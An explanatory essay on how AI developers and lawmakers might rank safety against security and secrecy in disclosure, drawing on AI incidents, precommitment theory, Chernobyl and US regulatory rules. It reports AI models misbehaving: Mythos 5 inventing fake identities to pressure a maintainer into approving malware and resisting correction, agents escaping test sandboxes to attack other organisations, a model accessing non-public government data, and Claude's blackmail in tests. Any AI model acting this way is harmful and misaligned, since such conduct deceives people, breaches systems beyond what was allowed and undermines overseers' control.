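# Deciding in advance what prevails when AI safety conflicts with security or secrecy

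## When do safety, security and secrecy conflict?

Companies that build advanced AI hold information that other people could use to protect themselves, such as test results on what a model can do and records of what it has done. Some of this information would also help a thief or an attacker, and some is merely embarrassing or commercially valuable. A priority rule, written before safety conflicts with security or secrecy, sets out which consideration prevails, when, and who may depart from the rule. Nuclear power, medicine, intelligence and software security all have such rules, and AI developers and lawmakers are now writing theirs.

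A break-in at OpenAI is an early example of a company deciding without a rule set in advance. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models. The public learned of the break-in in July 2024 from a New York Times report, republished in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives had told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and had also told the board of directors, according to the version in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public or the FBI. A later Reuters story, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security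 Lapses For Years*, adds that the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only message channels open to the whole company.

OpenAI's executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners, according to two unnamed people cited in The Star who knew of the incident. They said the executives also believed the hacker was acting alone, without links to any foreign state, and so did not regard the theft as a matter of national security. Both are reasons for thinking that OpenAI owed nobody outside the news, and neither is that disclosure would have helped an attacker. The second also depends on who the hacker was, which the FBI was better placed to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company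 was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

### The three terms

Safety means preventing harm to people from an AI system, whether through accident, misuse or actions the system takes without instruction. Security means protecting systems, information and model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves) from theft, intrusion or sabotage. Secrecy means keeping information from others for any reason.

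Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) draw the line between safety and security differently in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They confine safety to unintended harm and assign every deliberate attack to security, so a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code has caused a security failure. They acknowledge that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 uses "safety" more broadly, to include malicious use. The broader sense is more practical for questions of disclosure, because the people at risk need much the same warning whether the threat is an accident or a criminal.

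Their example of the difference between safety and security is still useful. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob can recompute to detect corruption from noise. A checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice needs an authentication code computed with a key that only she and Bob hold. The checksum works even if everyone knows how to compute it, but the authentication code stops working once anyone else has the key. Some secrecy is therefore part of security, so a developer's appeal to security cannot simply be dismissed.

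But companies also keep secrets for contractual, commercial and reputational reasons, which outsiders find hard to distinguish from security reasons. A developer with a legitimate security reason for silence can identify something an attacker could do with the information. That reason usually weakens once the developer has fixed the vulnerability, and it seldom justifies withholding the information from everyone. A commercial reason is that rivals would copy the work or investors would be alarmed, and a reputational one is that the company would look careless. One rough test is whether the reason would still hold if the company told only a government office that could keep the information confidential. Fear of bad publicity mostly fails this test. The reasons reported from 2023 also fail, since the hacker would have learned nothing from a confidential call to the FBI. The test is imperfect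 because governments also leak information and intruders get into their systems.

Commercial interest can lead a company to disclose too much as well as too little. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that publishing research attracts investment and talented staff. It also notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a safety reason for secrecy in 2023, saying that it rarely publishes work on capabilities because it does not want to speed up AI progress. That policy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each motive matters.

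### Five recurring conflicts

Outside evaluators need access to a model, but protecting its weights requires keeping copies and users to a minimum. Wasil and colleagues describe increasing levels of access, in which a developer lets outsiders send prompts to a model, fine-tune it (train it further on their own material) or hold the weights. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot find out how the model behaves after someone has retrained it to drop its safeguards, which a thief might well do. Giving the evaluator the weights makes that test possible, but it also creates another copy that could be stolen.

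Governments already face limits on access to unreleased models. In October 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The United States and Britain do have arrangements to evaluate models before release. The difference could be due to concern for protecting the weights, commercial caution or diplomacy. Outside testing also carries its own danger. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 the testing firm Irregular told four developers that their models had breached real systems during its tests.

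Need-to-know compartments also conflict with safety review inside a company. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, five people familiar with its practices told Reuters in the story that NDTV carried. The repository's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can now sift through it. Insiders are also a worry. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says it has restricted access to sensitive work and holds much of its most sensitive material in separate repositories.

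The case for compartments is strong, but they can make faults harder to notice. Three people said that OpenAI employees often modified the sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. A colleague from another team might notice such a problem, but only with access to the code. A safety reviewer who sees only what a project team chooses to show is not much of a check on that team. OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This makes finding faults a formal duty rather than a matter of chance, provided that the reviewers can see everything they need.

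Publishing a safety finding can also help attackers. Lin and colleagues note that transparency for safety may reveal a model's vulnerabilities, and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes an example of the conflict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had Anthropic's model Mythos 5 try to break into a simulated network. When its first efforts failed, the model created fake identities to press a real person to approve its attempts to install malware. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers, but still found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack. After Anthropic disclosed this in October 2026, people who maintain shared software had reason to distrust groups of seemingly helpful strangers. A criminal could learn from the same account that an AI model can keep up such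 a campaign.

A company can always release information later but can never take it back, which Wasil and colleagues offer as a reason to lean towards silence in doubtful cases. But if the danger is live, people go unprotected while the company stays silent, and a later announcement does not undo any harm done in the meantime. The argument is strongest for findings about what an attacker might do with a model, and it has little force when an intrusion has already happened and the victim does not know.

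Reporting an incident promptly can conflict with completing the investigation first. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, in an e-mail to a publicly listed address. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. OpenAI had already apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*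 (2026).

There was reason to investigate before giving notice. The review that found the Australian breach covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging items for people to examine, and a hasty notice can accuse the wrong party or send a ministry looking for damage that never occurred. Governments also differ in when they want to be told. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some ask for a deep analysis first while others "just want to know as soon as we know", according to The Straits Times. He promised Singapore immediate notice once the company was confident that an incident had occurred, but named no deadline. That promise is in tension with what Kwon had said nine days earlier, because it lets the company decide how long to wait.

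An employee's warning may also breach a confidentiality agreement. Employers have a fair claim to confidentiality, since a company could keep no secrets if every researcher could decide which ones to publish, and some of those secrets protect model weights from theft. Aschenbrenner's memo on foreign spying did not breach confidentiality, because it went to the board. In spring 2024 OpenAI dismissed him for leaking other information outside the company. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation". People outside the company cannot easily tell which account is right, and colleagues with concerns of their own may not be able to either. Later that spring it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity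 they had already earned. The company took steps to withdraw those terms. The 2023 break-in became public only because two people discussed it with reporters on condition of anonymity. Whistleblower protection can address part of this problem, but employees would still have to judge which secrets are safe to reveal.

### Where safety and security agree

These conflicts are easy to overstate, because protecting a model from intruders usually also protects the public from the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, so theft is immediately a safety problem. Lin and colleagues call security a prerequisite for safety and give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it. Security also depends on safety. A model that relies too readily on its inputs is unsafe in ordinary use, and an attacker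 can exploit the same weakness to extract sensitive information.

In several of the recent cases, safety and security were aligned, but another consideration took priority over both. Months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, two employees warned executives about the security of model testing. The executives told them that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which The Straits Times also reprinted from the New York Times. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, has written that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes the general picture and says it invests heavily in its defences. But if the employees' account is accurate, a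 rule ranking safety against security would not have helped them, because the competing consideration was a release date.

A priority rule between safety and security is needed only when the same information, given to the same recipient at the same time, would help to prevent harm and also help someone to cause it. Such cases become rarer when a developer stops treating disclosure as a yes-or-no decision. Wasil and colleagues stress that a developer can choose what to release, to whom and when. For example, it may be harmless to include a warning in a sealed report even if posting it on a public website would be reckless.

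### Who is told, and about what

Four recipients matter, and each can do different things with the information. Affected parties are the people or organisations whose systems or data an incident has touched. They can change passwords, check for damage and warn their own users, and they lose the most from delay. They may also have their own reasons for discretion. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI lets the organisations it finds in its review decide whether to be named publicly.

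Authorities (the police, regulators and security agencies) can investigate, compare reports from several companies and compel answers, and they can often receive details that would be dangerous to make public. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office. In the Australian case, the affected party and the authority were both parts of the same government, and an e-mail to a general inbox was a poor way to reach either. People other than the developer can also give notice. Associated Press reports that Transluce, a research lab, alerted the Canadian government to apparent hacking attempts by AI agents on the website of the national archives.

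Other developers can look for the same fault in their own systems if they are told about it. Constantin reports that in late July Irregular warned Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about breaches involving their models, which it described as a single issue, but the four companies went public separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. Of all recipients, competitors also have the most to gain commercially from technical detail, so a useful warning is often limited to the fault and its repair.

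The public can judge whether a company deserves trust, press for new laws and decide which products to use, but anything it is told stops being secret. It will therefore usually get less detail than the others, and often later. The length of the delay is a separate question from the amount of detail. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so because the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. Security might justify leaving the method out of such an announcement, but it is harder to see how it justifies withholding the event itself once the affected companies know and have fixed the vulnerability.

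Developers' disclosures also differ in whether they concern capabilities or incidents. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, whether or not any harm has occurred. An incident is an event that has already happened, often to a victim who has a clear claim to be told. A capability found in testing has no victim yet, so there may be no affected party to notify, and disclosing it can do damage. Criminals can learn from the disclosure which model is worth stealing or tricking, and competitors can be spurred on. According to evidence that Wasil and colleagues cite, the release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, probably hastened the spread of similar models through publicity and through what it revealed about methods. The case for keeping a capability from the public is therefore often stronger than the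 case for hiding an incident. An authority, however, may have more use for news of a capability, because there is still time to prepare.

An incident can also be evidence of a model's capabilities. When Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer, it was an incident for the maintainer and also evidence of what the model could do for someone who wanted such an attack to succeed. A notice to the maintainer needs to include the false names and the malicious code, while a report on the capability needs to include the test conditions and how often the behaviour recurred.

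## Why settle the order in advance?

The argument for a priority rule is that it works as precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly under temptation. A company that instead weighs safety against security and secrecy each time they conflict will have the facts of the case, but it will also have the most to lose by speaking.

### Precommitment

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster took his model of precommitment from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This works because Ulysses predicts how he will behave and hands control to people who cannot hear the song. A disclosure policy that the chief executive can waive is not much better than a note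 from Ulysses to himself, which would not have restrained him.

Elster later cautioned, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that people who write constitutions are often binding others rather than themselves. The same is true of lawmakers who regulate AI companies. A company that sets its own policy is closer to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, although the executives who write the policy may mostly be binding their successors.

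The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he arrived as a graduate student at the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who knows this has less hope of scaring it away. Similarly, if a developer has already given up the freedom to keep a breach quiet, a large customer gains nothing by pressuring it to do so.

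Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, reached a related result about governments that does not depend on weakness of will. Suppose a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it does best to pay for dams and levees. Builders can predict this, so they build, and the government pays. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, yet everyone would have done better under a law against building there. The error is to treat people's earlier behaviour as fixed, when it depended on what they expected the government to do. Kydland and Prescott's argument against discretion does not assume that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

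Disclosure can work the same way. Once millions of people use a model, disclosing a dangerous flaw hurts the developer and may help attackers, so fixing it quietly can look like the best choice. But executives who expect to have that option have less reason to hold back a release, so a reporting rule set in advance affects the release decision as well.

People may also find it easier to agree on a rule while the conflict is hypothetical. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. People who think the capability is imminent can agree because they expect the promise to matter soon, and so can people who doubt it will ever arrive, because they expect the promise to require little more than some testing. If they waited until after a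 bad test result, they would be arguing about a particular product with a launch date.

### A model of the decision

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker wants what the public wants, but a company with bad news usually has other interests too. A simple model shows how much they can matter. Suppose disclosing an event brings the public a benefit *B*, such as harm avoided, and a security loss *S*, such as help to attackers. Disclosure is best for society when *B* > *S*. The company counts only a share *a* of the benefit, because most of the people it would protect are strangers, and it bears a private cost *C* in lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment. It therefore discloses when *aB* > *S* + *C*.

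Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.25, *C* is 15, and ten events occur. In seven of them *B* is 100 and *S* is 20, so disclosure is better for society. In the other three *B* is 30 and *S* is 90, so silence is better. The company compares *aB* with *S* + *C*, which is 25 against 35 in each of the seven and 7.5 against 105 in each of the three, so it withholds all ten. It is right about the three, but society loses 80 in each of the seven, or 560 in all. Under a rule of always disclosing, society would lose only 60 in each of the three, or 180 in all.

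A confidential report to an authority can do better than either. Suppose it cuts the security cost by 80 per cent, to 4 in the seven cases and 18 in the three. If the authority can still achieve the whole public benefit, reporting is right in all ten cases. If it can achieve only half, perhaps because it cannot warn everyone at risk without revealing the secret, reporting is wrong in the three, because the benefit of 15 is less than the cost of 18.

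| Arrangement | Net benefit, seven events | Net benefit, three events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides, with public disclosure the only option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always disclose publicly | 560 | −180 | 380 |
| Always report confidentially, full benefit kept | 672 | 36 | 708 |
| Always report confidentially, half the benefit kept | 322 | −9 | 313 |

A confidential channel also changes what the company would choose to do voluntarily. If the channel keeps the full benefit, the company weighs 25 against 19 in the seven serious cases and reports them. Requiring reports then adds only the last three cases, worth 36 in total. If the channel keeps half the benefit, the company weighs 12.5 against 19 and goes back to silence. The quality of the authority therefore matters a great deal, and a channel that works well may achieve much of what a rule is meant to achieve.

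The case for a rule also depends on the mix of events. If six of the ten were better kept quiet, always disclosing would produce a loss of 360, compared with 320 from the company's silence. With the original mix, a company that counted slightly more than 35 per cent of the public benefit would correctly disclose the seven and withhold the three. The model shows that a company can withhold nearly everything without being malicious, but it does not show how large *a* and *C* are at any real company.

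The model is too favourable to the company in one respect, because it treats *B* and *S* as known. In practice the company has to estimate both while hoping for a particular answer. A more public-spirited company that counts half of the benefit would disclose the seven serious events, since 50 is more than 35. But if it persuaded itself that the security cost was 40 rather than 20, it would withhold them, and outsiders could seldom correct the estimate because the company would hold the evidence. OpenAI's executives relied on their own judgement in this way when they did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in.

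Disclosure also tends to get harder for a company the longer it waits. After a month, the company has to explain the delay as well as the event, so an executive who only meant to wait for better information may find disclosure less appealing every week.

### What people knew before Chernobyl

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, was destroyed on 26 April 1986. The people responsible for the reactor's design also decided what to do with bad news about it. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It includes a report by a Soviet state commission that re-examined the accident in 1990 and 1991.

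Operators shut down a reactor in an emergency by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. At Chernobyl, most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorber, and a fully raised rod had a column of water beneath its graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the descending graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, the reaction there briefly sped up. If the operators had raised nearly all the rods, pressing the emergency button could therefore increase the power before reducing it. Full insertion took 18 seconds, and the Soviet commission cites a calculation that, with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, the shutdown system would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

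Engineers discovered the effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4. The institute in charge of the reactor's science warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In 1984 the chief design organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. The limit never reached the operating instructions, and the designers did not change the rods. The IAEA group found that people had apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, but they did occur, in almost every detail, on the night of the accident.

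The plants did receive a notice, so the flaw was not a secret in the simplest sense. The operators knew they had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but they thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody told them that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. They broke the rule that night, as they had for several hours the previous day, and no instrument in the control room displayed the number of rods directly.

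Information about an earlier accident had spread even less. In November 1975 the first reactor of the series, at Leningrad, had an accident that released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. Yet in 1976 a ministry commission recommended work on the shutdown system, which the later Soviet commission took as a sign that the ministry commission's members knew the design was at fault. The people running the other plants did not learn the real causes. The IAEA group attributes this to poor communication between the organisations that operated the reactors, and does not claim that anyone ordered them to keep quiet.

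The clearest concealment came after the explosion. In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the rods, although reports to the Soviet government had identified some of the design defects by early June. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Western nuclear professionals endorsed the emphasis on human error while reassuring the public about their own reactors. Western analysts worked out the rod effect independently, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987. The IAEA group says its first report would have been different if it had known. The concealment was a serious failure towards everyone living near a reactor of the same type, but it cannot have caused the accident.

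Secrecy is therefore only part of the explanation. Poor exchange of safety information is one of nine broad problems the IAEA group lists. The others include weak safety analysis, too little independent review, operators' disregard for procedures and a regulator that could not resist pressure for production. The designers also seem not to have grasped the danger. The Soviet commission assumes that they knew about the defects but never calculated the possible consequences. If so, even a duty to disclose would not have led them to report how dangerous the defects were.

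Independent review might have brought in somebody who could do the calculation, and the IAEA group judges that it would surely have exposed the design's defects. Until 1984, however, the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for designing the reactor. This resembles the situation in the model, where the body that bad news would harm also decides how serious the news is.

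Some of this is still disputed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 repeated an old error about the temperature of the cooling water. He had a personal stake, since a Soviet court had convicted him over the accident. The IAEA group accepts that nobody may ever know whether the rods were the final cause, but calls it "reprehensible" that people had known of the flaw for so long without removing it. The 1984 notice is perhaps the most useful detail for anyone writing a disclosure rule. It would have satisfied a bare duty to inform, but no one had a duty to explain the danger to the operators or to check that the plants had acted on it.

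### Safety hoarding

The bad news in these examples concerns a flaw or an accident. AI companies may also keep useful safety research to themselves for commercial reasons, which critics call "safety hoarding". A company might want to advertise its models as safer than its rivals', or to avoid hostile headlines or stricter rules from regulators. If it withholds the research, other companies may build equally capable models without the best safety methods, and outside researchers may waste time repeating the work.

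There is fairly good evidence that much safety research remains unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work had not been published. The evidence about motives is weaker. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than rival models. Their accounts suggest a commercial motive, but they had left the company and were describing research in general, not safety research specifically.

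Companies also have innocent reasons for not publishing. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, many results are too minor to justify the effort, and some would teach people how to defeat a model's safeguards. Companies do sometimes publish work that embarrasses them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests, and much of the press coverage treated this as a defect peculiar to Claude. That reaction gives other companies a reason to withhold similar results.

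Self-driving cars are a partial parallel. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) investigated why the cars' makers seldom share crash data and found that companies regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But a car buyer pays for protection from a crash, whereas a customer who chooses a slightly safer chatbot gets almost none of the resulting reduction in catastrophic risk. Catastrophic safety is therefore a weaker selling point, and companies have less to gain by hoarding research on it. They have more to gain by hoarding safety research that also makes products more reliable or capable. Companies plausibly have an incentive to hoard safety research, and some testimony supports this, but nobody outside them can say how much research they withhold for this reason.

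### The case for discretion

Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion can do worse than a rule, because people respond to the policy they expect. Economists had long thought this impossible. As Stanley Fischer explained in a 1988 survey of monetary policy, they reasoned that a policymaker with discretion could adopt whatever a good rule would prescribe, and could do something else when circumstances changed. Kydland and Prescott's result did not make it any easier to write rules for unforeseen events. An AI company drafting a policy in 2023 might have covered stolen data and dangerous answers, but probably not an agent breaking into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

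Companies can also game rules. An if-then commitment needs a trigger, usually a test result, and the Carnegie Endowment points out that a model may appear to lack a capability and then display it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. A developer that wants to avoid the trigger can test half-heartedly, or not at all, so a duty to report its findings gives it a reason not to look. Carnegie proposes requiring a serious effort, by skilled people with enough time, to get the best performance out of the model. That helps, but deciding what counts as a "serious effort" brings back some of the discretion that the trigger was meant to remove.

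Alarms can also come too early. A model may pass a test of dangerous knowledge only because it memorised similar questions during training. Developers may also deliberately set the trigger below the capability they fear, to leave a margin for error, which makes early alarms more common. An early alarm does little harm if it only leads to more testing, but it does much more if the company has to announce publicly that its model can help build a weapon and the result turns out to be wrong. An authority that receives too many false alarms may also stop reading them carefully.

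These are good objections to a fixed ranking, such as a rule that safety always outranks security. They have less force against a default with exceptions, under which the company discloses unless the case falls within an exception written down beforehand, and the rule names who may grant the exception. Kydland and Prescott's proposal allows for this. They wanted rules simple enough for everyone to notice a departure, and hard to change "in all but emergency situations".

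The rule can settle who decides, and what happens in the meantime, when an event occurs that nobody foresaw. The crew at Chernobyl had planned to test the reactor at 700 megawatts or more of thermal power. When they could not get it back to that level, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200. The IAEA group advises stopping the test at such a moment and following a pre-planned process for evaluating any change. A disclosure rule could similarly require that every unfamiliar event go to a named reviewer by a deadline, with a confidential report as the interim step.

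Who grants the exceptions matters more than how they are worded. If the company grants its own, it will again compare *aB* with *S* + *C*, and in the invented example it will exempt all ten events. With an independent reviewer who made no mistakes, society would lose nothing. If the reviewer wrongly allowed silence in one of the seven cases and wrongly required disclosure in one of the three, society would lose 140, which is still less than the 180 lost by always disclosing. One more mistaken silence would raise the loss to 220, and always disclosing would then be better. Exceptions are therefore worth having only if the reviewer is independent and fairly accurate.

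A default is also of little use if the company can abandon it as soon as it becomes difficult to follow. When Carnegie described if-then commitments in 2024, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could rewrite them to suit the moment. Two years is a long time in AI, and a company may discover that its rule is dangerous as written. But the delay need only apply to changes that let the company withhold more information, so that they take effect too late to help with the event that prompted them. The company could still tighten its rule immediately.

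## How do other fields write such rules?

A rule that puts safety first is of little use unless it also specifies what triggers it, who decides, which requirements it overrides, which exceptions apply and what must happen afterwards. US authorities have settled these points for nuclear plants, chemical trade secrets, classified intelligence and software flaws. Most of their rules let one consideration prevail in narrow circumstances and then require the people involved to account for what they did. The rules seldom rank safety above security in general.

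### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants use armed guards, locked doors and searches to keep out saboteurs. These measures can hinder an emergency response, for example when guards stop arriving firefighters to search their vehicles. US rules allow a plant to suspend its security measures if following them would endanger the public.

This permission rests on a broader rule about emergencies. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, voted 5–0 in July 1982 to publish a proposed version. The current rule, section 50.54(x) of Title 10 in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no permitted action that would give equivalent or adequate protection is "immediately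 apparent". Because of the word "apparent", operators do not have to prove that no permitted alternative exists. Proving that could take longer than the emergency allows.

Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve the departure before anyone acts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and that they need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. Many plants had used an industry template that required the highest-ranking official to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC said plants could keep this arrangement but did not have to.

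Passing the decision upwards makes sense when the danger is physical and everyone in charge wants to prevent it. It would be riskier in a rule about disclosure, because a company's most senior people are the most exposed to the commercial cost of bad news.

Section 73.55(p), also in the eCFR, applies the same emergency test to suspending security measures, and a licensed operator must again approve. A separate provision lets a plant suspend security measures in severe weather to protect the guards. In that case the security supervisor or manager advises, but the operator still decides. The plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit, and report and document the suspension.

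These rules permit action without requiring it. That may be enough at a reactor, where the operators have little reason to insist on vehicle searches while a fire spreads. But a company with embarrassing news has a strong reason to stay silent. Permission to disclose would change little there, so a disclosure rule has to impose a duty.

National security also has an override. Under section 50.54(dd), a plant may depart from its licence in a national security emergency established by Congress or the President, if the action is immediately needed to meet objectives passed on through the NRC. The safety override stays in force unless the NRC directs otherwise during such an emergency. The regulations therefore name the body that would decide a direct clash between the two overrides, but leave the outcome open.

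Overrides are for emergencies, but most conflicts between safety and security start with ordinary changes, such as a new fence across an evacuation route. Section 73.58, as published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires a plant's operator to assess whether a planned change could harm safety or security before making it. These changes include maintenance, new procedures and new staff assignments. If the operator finds a potential conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take steps to keep the plant both safe and secure.

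The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would delete this section of the regulations and leave a single sentence elsewhere. Reactor operators would still have to assess and manage the effects of changes, but they would no longer have an explicit duty to tell staff about conflicts. The NRC considers that level of detail more suitable for guidance. Yet the same proposal would explicitly require other sites that hold moderately sensitive nuclear material to communicate conflicts, so the NRC evidently still sees some value in the requirement. The proposal would keep the power to suspend security in an emergency almost unchanged.

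The proposal was apparently still pending in October 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the NRC describing a different rule as its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order that prompted both. The duty to tell staff takes little effort to meet, and the failure to explain the rod rule to Chernobyl's operators is a good argument for keeping that duty.

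### Chemicals

A chemical manufacturer may have a legitimate secret in its formula, and a doctor treating a poisoned worker may need to know what the formula contains. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, addresses this conflict in 29 CFR 1910.1200(i). A company may leave a chemical's identity or exact concentration off the product's safety data sheet if it can support its trade secret claim. It must still describe the chemical's properties and effects and state on the sheet that it is withholding information.

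The exception applies when a treating clinician decides that there is a medical emergency and that the missing information is needed for treatment. The manufacturer, importer or employer must then disclose it immediately, whether or not the clinician has signed anything. Once circumstances permit, the company may ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement.

Outside an emergency, a health professional, an exposed employee or the employee's representative must first explain in writing why they need the information for health purposes and why other information would not be enough. They must also agree to keep what they learn confidential. A company that refuses has to give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and the person who asked can take the refusal to OSHA. The confidentiality agreement may provide for damages if someone breaks it, but the company may not demand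 a penalty bond in advance.

The most useful feature of this rule is that the clinician decides whether there is an emergency, so the company cannot weigh the patient's life against its own commercial loss. The rule also limits that loss, because one clinician learns the formula for one purpose and it stays secret from rivals. In the earlier arithmetic, almost all of the benefit of disclosure remains, while the company's loss falls close to zero.

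The rule depends on the clinician knowing whom to ask. It gives little help to a patient who cannot name the product, and an employer may have bought the chemical without learning its formula. OSHA can penalise a company that stalls, but too late to help the patient. The rule is also designed for one patient at a time. It does not require a manufacturer that discovers a new danger to notify every hospital, although other parts of the standard require it to update its safety data sheets.

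### Intelligence

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs classified information in the United States. Section 1.7 prohibits officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security. The prohibition applies even in an emergency, and no senior official can waive it.

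The order's prohibition on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment is hard to enforce because it concerns motives. An official who wants to hide a blunder can usually find some national security reason for secrecy, and the reason may even be partly true. The order allows people with authorised access to challenge a classification, and it provides for sanctions against officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently break the rules. But people without access cannot easily challenge the classification of a document they have never seen. The prohibition is still valuable because if an official openly argues for secrecy to avoid embarrassment, a colleague can reply that the order forbids it.

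Section 4.2(b) lets the head of an agency, or someone the head has designated, disclose classified information to people not normally eligible to receive it when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. Afterwards it must promptly notify the agency that originated the information, which under the implementing regulations means within 72 hours if the emergency allows and within 30 days at most. The information remains classified, so a police chief who learns of a bomb plot this way can act on the warning but may not publish it.

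Like the nuclear rules, section 4.2(b) only gives permission, but Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, creates a duty to warn. A US intelligence agency that acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting the victim. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. If the agency is unsure whether the information meets the threshold, it should lean towards warning, unless a ground for a waiver applies.

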